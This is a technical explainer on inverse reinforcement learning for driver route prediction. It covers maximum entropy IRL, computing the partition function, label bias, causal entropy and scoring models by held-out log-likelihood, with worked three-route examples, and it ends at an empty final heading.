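# Scoring learned reward models by how well they predict human paths

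## Learning a reward from observed paths

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), also known as inverse optimal control, infers a reward from observed behaviour. The reward is a number attached to each thing an agent might do. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with the reward and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. Economists independently developed nearly the same mathematics under the name dynamic discrete choice, as Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in their survey of both fields, *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

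IRL is appealing because people can often do a task well without being able to write down the trade-offs they are making. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) gives driving as an example. Drivers care about speed, safety, comfort and more, and few could state how much weight they give each, but how they drive provides evidence of those weights. According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application so far learned travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips.

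Researchers can also use a learned reward to predict paths. They can take a start and a destination not used in the learning, compute the path that scores highest under the reward, and compare it with the path the person took.

### A road network as a decision problem

The usual framework is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and a rule for which state follows each action. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) made every road segment a state and every possible move from one segment to the next an action. Their map of the Pittsburgh area had more than 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. In their model, each action always leads to the same next state, so a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. A path is the sequence of states and actions from the start of a trip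 to its end.

The destination is an absorbing state, where the trip ends and no further cost accrues. Trips to different destinations are therefore, strictly speaking, different decision problems. Ziebart and colleagues assumed that drivers' tastes do not depend on where they are heading, so they could pool thousands of trips and learn one set of tastes from all of them.

*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route and activity choice, stresses that legal and physical limits, such as one-way streets, belong in the network and not in the reward. Otherwise, a flexible reward will represent them as preferences. The review also points out that the state has to contain everything that affects the next choice. If a driver's habits or the traffic news matter and the state omits them, the learned reward will be distorted.

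Next come the features, the measurable properties of a road that a driver might care about. In a companion paper on the same taxi drivers, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, described a path by its mileage on each type of road, at each speed category and with each number of lanes, together with its count of each kind of turn. Each feature has a weight, and the cost of a path is the weighted sum of its features:

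cost(path) = θ₁f₁ + θ₂f₂ + … + θₖfₖ

Here each f is the path's total for one feature, such as miles of highway, and each θ is the weight on that feature. Reward is the negative of cost, so the path with the lowest cost has the highest reward. Since features add up along the way, a path's cost is the sum of its segments' costs, and an ordinary shortest-path search can find the lowest-cost path. The weights apply to kinds of road rather than particular roads, so they also determine the cost of streets that no one in the data has driven.

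The example from here on is a driver who wants to get from A to B and can take three routes. The learned weights are 1 per mile of highway, 2 per mile of street and 1 per turn.

| Route | Highway miles | Street miles | Turns | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 13 |

Route 3 is the shortest, at five miles, but has the highest cost. Route 1 is two miles longer and has the lowest cost. The costs are in no particular unit.

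### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

IRL infers unknown weights from known routes. If a driver takes route 1 every day, for example, the task is to find weights that make that route the best choice.

The weights above make route 1 the cheapest, and so do the same weights doubled, which give costs of 20, 22 and 26. If no weight is negative, route 1 is cheapest or tied for cheapest whenever a mile of street costs at least one and a half times as much as a mile of highway, whatever the weight on a turn. A year of identical commutes therefore puts only a loose lower limit on that ratio and leaves the rest undetermined. Setting every weight to zero also makes route 1 optimal, because every route then has a cost of zero and all of them tie.

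Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), called this problem degeneracy and treated it as a key issue in every version of IRL they studied. They proposed choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed behaviour as widely as possible from the alternatives. Margin methods develop this idea by learning costs under which the demonstrated path beats every other path by a required gap.

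More data of the same kind would not settle the matter. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), note that the reward stays unidentifiable even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour, a point they trace to Russell in 1998. Nor are the empty solutions a mere curiosity. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, warn that an optimisation program which only checks whether a reward fits may well return one that is equal everywhere and so cannot tell good behaviour from bad. (Their decision problems never end. On a road trip, which does end, a flat charge per segment would still favour routes with few segments, and the truly empty case is zero.)

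Inferring reward from behaviour also requires an assumption about how reward produces behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that every IRL algorithm needs such a behavioural model, and that the real relation between human preferences and human behaviour is very complex. The reasoning about route 1 used the simplest model, in which the driver always takes the path with the highest total reward. Much of the later work uses a less strict model, in which a path's probability grows exponentially with its total reward.

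### People do not agree on the best route

The simplest model runs into trouble as soon as it meets real drivers. Before fitting anything, Ziebart and colleagues surveyed 21 college students who drove regularly in the city. Each student saw four maps with a familiar start and destination and several marked routes, and picked a favourite in each of six situations. For the pair of endpoints that the students knew best, which was also the pair they disagreed about most, the votes fell like this:

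| Route | Early morning | Morning rush | Saturday noon | Evening rush | After snow | Midnight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| G | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

In each of the six situations, no more than 8 of the 21 students chose the same route. Only six students kept the same route in all six, while eleven used two routes and four used three. Commercial map services also disagreed. Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint recommended route E, which no more than two students chose in any situation, while MapQuest recommended D and Yahoo! Maps recommended A.

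This survey of students choosing lines on a map is small, and the table shows the most contested of the four cases, but larger records of actual driving support the same conclusion. Ziebart and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 35% of 2,517 routes, driven by 102 people, were the fastest available. The finding comes from *Trip Router with Individualized Preferences (TRIP)* (2006), for which Letchner, Krumm and Horvitz placed GPS loggers on the dashboards of Seattle residents for two weeks each. The *Cabbie* paper says the routes were compared with those of a commercial route planner, which is slightly inaccurate. The 35% (34.5% before rounding) refers to the fastest route according to road speeds that Letchner and colleagues estimated from the GPS logs. Agreement with a conventional planner was lower, at 30%.

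Those figures exaggerate how far drivers stray from the expected route. Letchner and colleagues counted two routes as the same only if they shared 95% of their distance, so even a modest detour counted as a mismatch. Tang, Levinson and Cheng cite their own earlier research, in which fewer than 40% of commuters took the shortest path but 90% took one within five minutes of it. People seem to choose among a handful of decent routes, and it is hard to predict which one.

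Part of the reason is that tastes differ. In the student survey, nine people disliked exploring an unfamiliar area and eight liked it. Beliefs differ too. *A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) presents a case study of travellers with the same origin, destination and departure time, for whom the fastest route took 11.5 minutes. In the fitted model, one traveller took a detour because they expected the fastest route to take 25.9 minutes and the chosen one 17.7. These expected times are inferred, since nobody asked the traveller, but the explanation is a natural one. Letchner and colleagues concede that their data cannot distinguish a driver who prefers a slower road from one who doesn't know about the faster one.

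*Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers to (Not) Use or Follow Recommended Optimal Routes* (2019) cites research in which some drivers took a different route to work each day. Economists explain this variation by assuming that the driver always picks the best option, but partly for reasons the analyst cannot see, so the choices look random. Others attribute it to error, and it is rarely possible to tell from the recorded routes alone which explanation is right.

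Some of the apparent inconsistency in observed paths is measurement error. GPS readings in the Seattle data were typically off by about ten metres, so nearly every point was off the road and software had to guess the street. Tran and colleagues warn against mistaking this kind of error for randomness in people's behaviour.

Ambiguous rewards are a bigger problem when drivers are inconsistent. Suppose three people drive from A to B and each takes a different route. All three routes can be optimal under one set of weights only if they have exactly the same score. Weights of 2 for a highway mile, 3 for a street mile and 0 for a turn give each route a score of 15, and setting every weight to zero also makes the scores equal. Such weights are consistent with every trip but don't rank any of the three routes above the others. Ziebart and colleagues therefore gave up on predicting every choice perfectly.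 Their "more modest goal" was a model that puts as much probability as possible on the routes that drivers prefer.

### Prediction as a test

Nobody can observe a driver's true reward. In a simulation, the researcher writes the reward and can check the learned one against it, but this isn't possible for a taxi driver. Drivers can name the things that influence them, which helps in choosing features, but few could say how much weight they give to avoiding a left turn. Judging the model by the routes it recommends is almost as hard, since people disagree about which route is good. Ziebart and colleagues made this point and instead tested how well the model predicted the next turn, the route to a known destination, and the destination of a half-finished trip. Each prediction can be checked against the GPS record. This gives only indirect evidence about the reward because, as Rawat and Rust show,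 a reward can fit behaviour perfectly and still differ from the true one.

A model has to be tested on trips that were not used to train it. With enough features, it can reproduce its training trips almost exactly while learning little that carries over to new ones. The *Cabbie* model ran this risk because it had a separate feature for each road segment in addition to its general features, so its designers added a penalty on large weights. The standard precaution is to divide the trips before fitting, fit the weights on the training data alone, and compute the score on the rest, the held-out data. Ziebart and colleagues trained on 80% of the taxi routes and held out 20% in the *Cabbie* paper, but trained on 20% and held out 80% in the maximum entropy paper. In both cases the held-out trips come from the same drivers in the same city as the training trips, so a good score supports claims about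 those drivers and roads but is little evidence of how the model would perform elsewhere.

How a researcher can score a model depends on the form of its prediction. Some models return a single path. With costs of 10, 11 and 13 for routes 1, 2 and 3, such a model predicts route 1. If the driver takes route 2, the prediction is wrong, even though the two routes' costs differ by only 1. The researcher can at most give partial credit for the stretches of road that the two routes share. Other models return a distribution over paths, which assigns a probability to each possible route. A distribution can give route 2 a probability close to that of route 1, and route 3 a lower one. Turning the costs into probabilities requires a further rule.

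In the survey, route A is the best single prediction for the whole group during the morning rush hour, but it is wrong for 13 of the 21 students. No model that predicts the same route for everyone can do better. A distribution could still describe the group correctly by giving route A a probability of about 38%, route C about 24%, and so on for the other routes.

A model is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns match observed frequencies. For example, drivers take about 30% of the routes to which a calibrated model assigns a probability of 30%.

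## Turning a reward into a probability for every path

Costs of 10, 11 and 13 rank the three routes from A to B, but many sets of probabilities fit that ranking. Maximum entropy IRL (MaxEnt), which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the set that is as uncertain as possible while still reproducing certain averages in the observed trips.

### Matching averages and assuming nothing more

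The averages are feature counts, such as highway miles per trip and turns per trip. A model's expected count for a feature is the sum, over all paths, of the path's count times its probability. Abbeel and Ng had already argued for matching these counts. Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, a model that matches the drivers' average counts earns the same average reward as they do, whatever the drivers' true weights are.

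Different path probabilities can produce the same counts. Suppose highway mileage is the only feature and the observed trips average three highway miles. Route 1 has six highway miles, route 2 has three, and route 3 has none. The average would be three if every driver took route 2, if half took route 1 and half took route 3, or if a third took each route.

Entropy measures how uncertain a distribution is:

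entropy = −Σ P(path) ln P(path)

The entropy is 0 for the first pattern, 0.69 for the second and 1.10 for the third, which is the maximum for three routes. Under the principle of maximum entropy, which dates to Jaynes in 1957, we choose the third. The first pattern implies a liking for route 2 and the second implies an aversion to it, but an average of three highway miles isn't evidence of either.

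With several features, the task is to maximise the entropy subject to one constraint per feature (expected count equals observed count) and one more that makes the probabilities sum to one. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each constraint, w₁ to wₖ for the features and μ for the sum, and sets the derivative with respect to each path's probability to zero:

−ln P(path) − 1 + w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ + μ = 0

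Solving for the probability gives

P(path) = exp(w₁f₁ + … + wₖfₖ) × exp(μ − 1)

The first exponent is a weighted sum of the path's features, which is the form the reward already had. The multipliers are the reward weights (the cost weights θ with the sign reversed). The last factor is the same for every path, and its only job is to make the probabilities add up to one. So

P(path) = exp(reward(path)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(reward(path)) over all allowed paths

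Z is the partition function. The formula has lasted well: *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same distribution and the same Z.

Besides its neutrality, the maximum entropy principle has a justification based on prediction. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) describes a game in which an adversary may choose the true distribution from all those that fit the data. In this game, the maximum entropy distribution minimizes the forecaster's worst-case expected log-loss, a penalty for giving low probability to what happens.

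Economists reach the same formula by assuming that drivers choose the best option, partly for reasons the analyst cannot see. Rawat and Rust explain that the choice probabilities take this exponential form if the unseen part of the reward follows the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve.

### The three routes

Under this rule, paths with equal rewards have equal probabilities. If one path's reward is one unit lower than another's, its probability is the other's divided by e, about 2.718. Only differences in reward affect the probabilities, so it is easiest to measure each path against the best one.

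| Route | Cost | Weight relative to the best route | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.368 | 0.260 |
| 3 | 13 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

The weights sum to 1.418, and dividing each by that sum gives the probabilities.

This removes some of the ambiguity in the learned weights. Doubling all the weights still leaves route 1 with the highest reward, but it changes the probabilities to 0.879, 0.119 and 0.002, so the spread of drivers over the routes is evidence about the scale of the reward. Setting every weight to zero is also no longer a trivial solution, because it gives each route a probability of one third.

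### Fitting the weights

The logarithm of an observed path's probability is its reward minus ln Z. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the weights that make the average of this quantity over the training trips as high as possible. When a reward weight rises slightly, the first term changes at a rate equal to the observed feature count, and ln Z changes at a rate equal to the model's expected count. The gradient for each weight is therefore

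observed count − expected count

At the peak, the gradient is zero and the counts match. Matching counts was the constraint in the entropy problem, so the two procedures find the same weights.

Suppose that out of ten trips from A to B, five follow route 1, four follow route 2 and one follows route 3. The comparison with the current model looks like this:

| Feature | Observed per trip | Expected under the model | Difference |
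|---|---|---|---|
| Highway miles | 4.2 | 5.01 | −0.81 |
| Street miles | 2.2 | 1.66 | +0.54 |
| Turns | 2.1 | 2.04 | +0.06 |

The model predicts that drivers take the highway more often than they actually do. A gradient step lowers the reward for highway miles and slightly raises it for street miles and turns. Training then recomputes the expected counts with the new weights and repeats both steps until the expected counts match the observed ones.

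When each action has a fixed result, as on a road network, the likelihood has no false peaks where this procedure could get stuck. Gleave and Toyer point out that the likelihood view also works when a neural network replaces the weighted sum. The argument from matching feature counts no longer applies in that case, but the method still seems to work well in practice.

### Computing Z without listing the paths

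Three routes are easy to list, but the number of paths through a city grows exponentially with their length. The way round this is to build Z up from the destination, one road segment at a time. Let Z(s) be the sum of exponentiated rewards over all paths from state s to the destination. Every such path starts with some action and continues from the state the action leads to, so

Z(s) = Σ exp(reward of the action) × Z(next state), summed over the actions available in s

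with Z = 1 at the destination.

Suppose routes 1 and 2 share their first three highway miles and a turn, which together cost 4, and then split at a junction J. From J to B, route 1 costs another 6 and route 2 another 7. Route 3 leaves A by a different road and costs 13 in total.

The backward pass starts at B, where Z is 1. At J, Z is e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁷, or 0.00339. At A, Z is e⁻⁴ × 0.00339 + e⁻¹³, or 0.0000644, which equals e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹¹ + e⁻¹³. The pass computes Z at J only once, however many routes go through J.

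The same numbers give the probability of each action, which is its share of Z at the state where the driver chooses. At A, the road towards J has a share of 0.965 and route 3 has 0.035. At J, route 1 has 0.731 and route 2 has 0.269. Multiplying the probabilities along route 1 gives 0.965 × 0.731 = 0.705, as before.

The forward pass then starts with a probability of 1 at A and divides it through the network according to these shares, so 0.965 reaches J, from which 0.705 continues along one branch and 0.260 along the other. This gives the expected number of visits to each stretch of road. Multiplying those visits by the features of each stretch gives the expected counts for the gradient. Each step of the fitting needs one backward and one forward pass per trip, though trips to the same destination can share a backward pass.

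In practice, programs store ln Z instead of Z. A path with a cost of 1,000 has a weight of e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which rounds to zero in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Singh and Ye, 2021) recommends factoring out the largest term first, as in the route table, where every route is compared with the best one. In the example, this gives ln Z = −10 + ln(1.418) = −9.65.

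Barnes and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, ran into this problem when they tried a faster off-the-shelf solver that had no logarithmic version. It was accurate for the few roads near the destination but often gave impossible negative values further away. They instead made training 16% faster, with no loss of accuracy, by starting the usual backward pass from the reward of the best path from every road. The pass normally starts from the destination alone, so it needs at least as many sweeps as there are segments on the way to the most distant origin.

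### Why choosing turn by turn can go wrong

An older way to turn a reward into probabilities treats each junction separately. Ramachandran and Amir used it in 2007 for Bayesian IRL, which infers a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one. At each state, the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of the best total reward still available after taking it. A driver at A would compare the best route via J with the best route by the other road, choose between them with some randomness, and do the same again at J.

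Ziebart and colleagues use three equally good paths, two of which share their first stretch, to illustrate the problem. MaxEnt gives each path a probability of one third. The action-based model gives each of the two options at A a probability of one half, because they are equally good. The separate path therefore gets one half, and the two that share a first stretch get one quarter each. The table shows the results of both models for the network with junction J.

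| Costs of routes 1, 2 and 3 | Model | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | MaxEnt | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| | Action-based | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 10, 10, 10.5 | MaxEnt | 0.384 | 0.384 | 0.233 |
| | Action-based | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.378 |
| 10, 11, 13 | MaxEnt | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 |
| | Action-based | 0.696 | 0.256 | 0.047 |

With costs of 10, 10 and 10.5, the action-based model gives the worst route the highest probability. Its probabilities also depend on the direction of travel. Three equally good routes would each get a probability of one third on the way back from B, where all three roads separate at once.

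This is label bias, a term from research on labelling sequences such as the words of a sentence. At each junction, probability is split only among the paths that leave it, so a path through many junctions loses probability at each one. The effect is small when one route is clearly better than the others, as in the last two rows.

MaxEnt avoids label bias because Z at J counts both ways of continuing. With three equal routes, the road towards J has twice the weight of the other road, so it gets two thirds at A, and each branch then gets half of that. The general reason is easiest to see with V(s) = ln Z(s), the soft value of a state. An ordinary value function records the reward of the best continuation. The soft value replaces that maximum with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials (log-sum-exp), so good alternatives raise it too. The probability of an action is then

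exp(reward of the action + V(next state) − V(current state))

Along a path, each intermediate V is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the total reward and V at the start remain, so the product is exp(reward)/Z, however many junctions the path passes. Gleave and Toyer prove this for any problem with a fixed start and actions that have fixed results.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues note in *Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* that the action-based model's likelihood can also have several peaks, so fitting may stop at the wrong one.

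This doesn't prove that drivers weigh up whole paths. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all the options over the next stretch and plan only roughly after that. Their hybrid model does something similar, using soft values for a set number of steps and the single best path beyond them. With ten steps, it predicted Google Maps routes slightly better than either pure model. MaxEnt is also biased towards areas with many overlapping, nearly identical routes, because it counts every path separately.

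### Loops and restricted sets of paths

A driver can go round the block any number of times before moving on, so the set of allowed paths is infinite and Z may be too. If two loops start and end at J and each has a reward of −1, each circuit contributes a factor of 2 × e⁻¹ = 0.736. Summing over every possible number of circuits multiplies Z(J) by 1 + 0.736 + 0.736² + …, or about 3.8. With a third loop of the same reward, the factor rises to 1.104 and the sum grows without limit, even though every loop has a negative reward.

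Barnes and colleagues worked out the general condition for Z to be finite. There are more long paths than short ones, but each long path has a lower weight. Z is finite if the weights shrink faster than the number of paths grows. This can be checked with a matrix containing the exponentiated reward of every move between roads other than the destination. Z is finite if the largest eigenvalue of that matrix is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1.

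Ziebart and colleagues point out that the best-fitting weights must give a finite Z, because every observed trip ends. But Z may not be finite for the weights tried during fitting. Barnes and colleagues saw large spikes in the training loss when rewards came close to zero, and controlled them by carefully choosing the starting weights, step sizes and stopping rules.

A model with a finite Z can still describe driving poorly. In the example with two loops, the model predicts that 74% of the drivers who reach J make at least one circuit. For their taxi model, Ziebart and colleagues therefore summed over a smaller, fixed class of reasonably good paths, which sped up the computation and limited the number of cycles.

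The choice of class affects every probability. If route 3 drops out of the example, the probabilities of routes 1 and 2 rise from 0.705 and 0.260 to 0.731 and 0.269. Two models' likelihoods are therefore comparable only if both models use the same class of paths. A route outside the class has a probability of zero, so a very small class also limits which routes a model can predict. Barnes and colleagues rejected the idea of ranking the five or so routes that Google Maps proposes for a trip, because the route the traveller took was often not among them.

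### When the result of an action is partly luck

So far each action has had one possible result. For cases where chance also affects the result, Ziebart and colleagues (2008) multiply a path's exponentiated reward by the probabilities of the chance events along it. They presented this as an approximation for when randomness has little effect on behaviour. When the effect is large, the formula assigns probabilities as if people could choose to be lucky.

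Gleave and Toyer show this with a risky shortcut. In a similar example, a driver can take a valley road with a reward of −3, or a mountain pass with a reward of −1 if it is open and −101 if it is closed. The pass is closed half the time, and the driver only finds out at the top. The valley road has a weight of e⁻³ = 0.050. The pass has a weight of ½ × e⁻¹ = 0.184 when open and practically none when closed. The formula therefore predicts that 79% of drivers take the pass and hardly any find it closed. But half of those who try the pass would find it closed, and its average reward is −51.

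Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, fixed this by changing which uncertainty the model maximises. The entropy of a whole path includes uncertainty about chance events, so maximising it favours actions with unpredictable results. Causal entropy adds up only the uncertainty about each action, given what the person knows when taking it. The backward pass changes in one place:

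- 2008 approximation: value of an action = its reward + ln(average of Z over the possible next states)
- Causal entropy: value of an action = its reward + average of ln Z over the possible next states

Averaging before taking the logarithm lets one lucky outcome dominate. If we take the logarithm first, the pass has a value of −51 and the valley road −3, so the probability of taking the pass is effectively zero. The 2010 paper also proves that the causal version has the lowest worst-case log-loss when a forecaster predicts each action from what has already happened.

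The drawback is that a path's probability no longer depends only on its total reward. *Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games and GNEP Framework* (2024) corrects a formula from earlier work that keeps the reward in the exponent instead of using the soft values of the actions. When every action has a fixed result, as in a road network like Pittsburgh's, the two kinds of entropy are equal and the earlier formula holds.

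### Exact and approximate computation

Snoswell and colleagues compared the published algorithms and public code with the formula they were supposed to implement. They concluded that the 2008 algorithm and its 2010 revision (a correction to the same paper, separate from the causal method) only approximate the expected visits, and that most public code had copied these algorithms. Ziebart confirmed this in correspondence.

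Their own algorithm computes the visits exactly for all paths up to the length of the longest observed one. It combines a forward sum over the ways of reaching a state with a backward sum over the ways of continuing from it. Observed paths of different lengths make this slow, so they pad the shorter ones with an artificial final state. The running time then grows in proportion to the maximum length instead of its square.

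They tested the exact algorithm on FrozenLake, a standard toy problem with 16 squares and partly random moves, using 50 demonstrations and 50 repeats. The true reward is known, so they could measure how much value an agent loses by acting on the learned reward. The average loss was 55 with the exact algorithm, 634 with the 2008 algorithm and 597 with the revision. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations was also much better with the exact algorithm, at −133 against −336 and −365. They did not test the causal entropy method, which is the more natural alternative when moves are random.

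The proof that the older algorithms depart from the exact formula is weak evidence that they predict behaviour badly. It uses a world in which every action leads to every state with equal probability. There, the older algorithms predict equal visits to all states whatever the reward, while the exact formula predicts more visits to states with high rewards. But no agent could steer towards those states, so any real agent would visit all states equally, as the older algorithms predict.

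The proof also does not cover road networks, where turns have fixed results. But Snoswell and colleagues found that the 2008 algorithm did far worse than theirs on taxi trips in Porto, and worse than predicting the shortest path, so some other difference must explain this. When results are fixed and there is a single known destination, the backward and forward passes described above give the exact MaxEnt probabilities once they have converged.

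For problems with too many states to sweep through, including continuous motion, even an approximate pass may be infeasible. *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025) calls the partition function, Z, difficult to estimate and trains a separate model to infer a person's goal without it. Without a usable estimate of Z, a model can still rank two paths to the same destination by reward, but it cannot assign either a probability.

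## Scoring path probabilities on held-out behaviour

Once a model gives every path a probability, a researcher can look up the probability of each path that people actually took. The average held-out log-likelihood is the mean logarithm of those probabilities over n trips that played no part in the fitting:

score = (1/n) × Σ ln P(observed path, given its start and destination)

The logarithm of a probability is never above 0, so the best possible score is 0. A model reaches it only by giving a probability of 1 to every path taken. Log-loss is the same score with the sign reversed.

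### Ten new trips

Suppose ten more people drive from A to B. Six take route 1, three take route 2 and one takes route 3. The model with costs of 10, 11 and 13 scores as follows:

| Route | Trips | Probability | Logarithm | Trips × logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.705 | −0.349 | −2.094 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.260 | −1.349 | −4.047 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.035 | −3.349 | −3.349 |

The last column adds up to −9.490, so the average is −0.949. The single trip on route 3 accounts for more than a third of the total.

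A uniform guess of one third per route scores −1.099. The observed frequencies (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) score −0.898, the highest score that any fixed set of probabilities can get on these ten trips. Nobody could have made that forecast in advance, since the frequencies come from the test trips.

The model's score can be calculated more quickly from the trips' average cost. The logarithm of a path's probability is its negative cost minus ln Z. The ten trips have an average cost of 10.6 and ln Z is −9.651, so the score is −10.6 + 9.651 = −0.949.

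### Why the true probabilities score best

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Gneiting and Raftery define proper scoring rules in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005, journal version 2007). A rule is proper if no forecast has a higher expected score than the true probabilities, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower one. They trace the general idea and the logarithmic score to at least Good in 1952.

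The proof for the logarithmic score is short. Let p be the true probabilities of the paths and q the model's. The model's expected score is Σ p ln q, and a forecaster who knew the truth would expect Σ p ln p. The shortfall is

Σ p ln p − Σ p ln q = Σ p ln(p/q)

This quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from the truth. It can't be negative, because ln x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = q/p gives

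Σ p ln(q/p) ≤ Σ (q − p) ≤ 0

where the sums run over the paths that drivers might take. The left-hand side is minus the divergence. So the divergence is at least zero, and it is zero only if q equals p for every path.

If drivers' true probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then −0.898 of the model's −0.949 score comes from drivers' unpredictability and −0.051 from the model's errors. We can't calculate this split on a real road network, because most trips have their own start and destination, which leaves too little data to estimate the true probabilities for each pair. But the unpredictable part is the same for every model tested on the same trips, so it cancels when we subtract one score from another. The difference between two models' scores is therefore more informative than either score alone.

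Averaging the probabilities of the observed paths without taking logarithms isn't a proper scoring rule. In the example, reporting the true probabilities would score 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46 on average, while claiming certainty about route 1 would score 0.60.

Gneiting and Raftery use 16,015 forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest to show the damage this can do. The forecasts came from five runs of a weather model, and the runs agreed too closely, with actual errors about 1.55 times as large as their spread implied. Four proper scores were best when the spread was multiplied by factors between 1.62 and 2.41. The average-probability score was best at a factor of 0.05, which amounts to claiming almost no uncertainty.

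### What accuracy misses

The hit rate is the share of trips on which the driver took the model's most probable route. It is proper but not strictly proper, so the true probabilities get the best possible hit rate and so do many false ones. Multiplying all the costs in the example by a positive number shows how much it misses:

| Costs multiplied by | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 | Hit rate | Score |
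|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.583 | 0.320 | 0.096 | 60% | −0.899 |
| 1 | 0.705 | 0.260 | 0.035 | 60% | −0.949 |
| 2 | 0.879 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 60% | −1.329 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0000003 | 60% | −3.007 |

The multiplier is the reward scale. The textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (2025) explains that, under the same exponential formula, drivers choose almost at random when the scale is near zero, and nearly all take the lowest-cost path when it is high. Route 1 is the best route at every scale in the table, so the hit rate stays the same while the log-likelihood changes. Doubling the costs is enough to make the model score worse than a uniform guess. With costs five times as high, the model gives route 3 a probability of about three in ten million, though one driver in ten took it.

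The best multiplier for these ten trips is about 0.61. A researcher who picked it by looking at them would have turned test data into training data, so the choice has to come from other trips. (Costs from a margin method need a fitted scale of this kind before they can have a log-likelihood at all.)

Whether the scale matters depends on the use. A navigation app that displays one route needs only the ranking, but a system that warns drivers about a jam on a road they may be about to take needs an estimate of how likely they are to take it.

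A model's entropy provides a further check, because the negative of the entropy is the model's expected score if its probabilities are right. With the original costs, the expected score is −0.714 and the actual score is −0.949. With costs multiplied by five, the expected score is −0.040 and the actual score is −3.007. Both models are overconfident, the second much more so. A reliability curve can show at which probabilities the overconfidence occurs.

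### Reading a reported score

Log-loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. Dividing by 0.693 converts nats to bits, so the model's log-loss of 0.949 nats is 1.37 bits. This is roughly the average number of binary digits needed to record a driver's route with a code built from the model's probabilities, compared with 1.58 for a code built from a uniform guess.

Exponentiating the score gives the geometric mean of the probabilities. This is e^−0.949 = 0.387 for the model, 0.333 for the uniform guess, 0.407 for the observed frequencies and 0.049 for the model with costs multiplied by five.

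A score can be reported per path or per step, and the same predictions can look poor per path but good per step. Suppose trips of 60 road segments have an average score of −6 per path. The geometric-mean probability is then about 1 in 400 for a whole path, but about 90% per segment, where the score is −0.1. The per-step score also depends on how the map divides roads into segments. Splitting every segment in two adds 60 steps per trip at which the driver has no choice, which halves the loss per step without changing the predictions.

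The natural baseline for a fixed list of N paths is a uniform guess, which scores −ln N. If loops make the set of paths infinite, no uniform distribution exists, but the baseline can instead be an imaginary driver who picks a legal exit at random at each junction.

One can also divide the model's improvement over the baseline by the improvement a perfect model would make, which here gives (1.099 − 0.949)/1.099, or about 14%. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. A uniform baseline over a fixed list avoids the problem because its score is the same whichever path the driver takes.

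The model beats the uniform guess by 0.150 nats per trip, which adds up to 1.50 over ten trips and makes the ten trips e^1.50 = 4.5 times as probable under the model as under the uniform guess. This is weak evidence because the scores of individual trips vary so much that the standard error of the 0.150 is about 0.31. With 1,000 independent trips and the same variation, the standard error would be 0.03, but repeated trips by the same few drivers are not independent.

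Gneiting and Raftery argue that scores can be compared directly only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Otherwise, a model may score better just because its cases were easier. Comparisons of path predictions can violate this condition in at least two ways.

Changing the set of allowed paths can raise the score. Suppose a researcher considers only routes 1 and 2, and discards the trip on route 3 because it isn't in the set. The score rises from −0.949 to −0.647. Most of this gain comes from discarding the trip that was hardest to predict, since the original three-route model scores −0.682 on the other nine.

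The other is to change the map. Suppose a more detailed map divides route 1 into two variants, and the model splits route 1's probability equally between them. The log probability of each of the six trips on route 1 then falls by ln 2 = 0.693, and the average falls to −1.365, even though the model predicts everything on the old map as well as before.

### The worst-case guarantee

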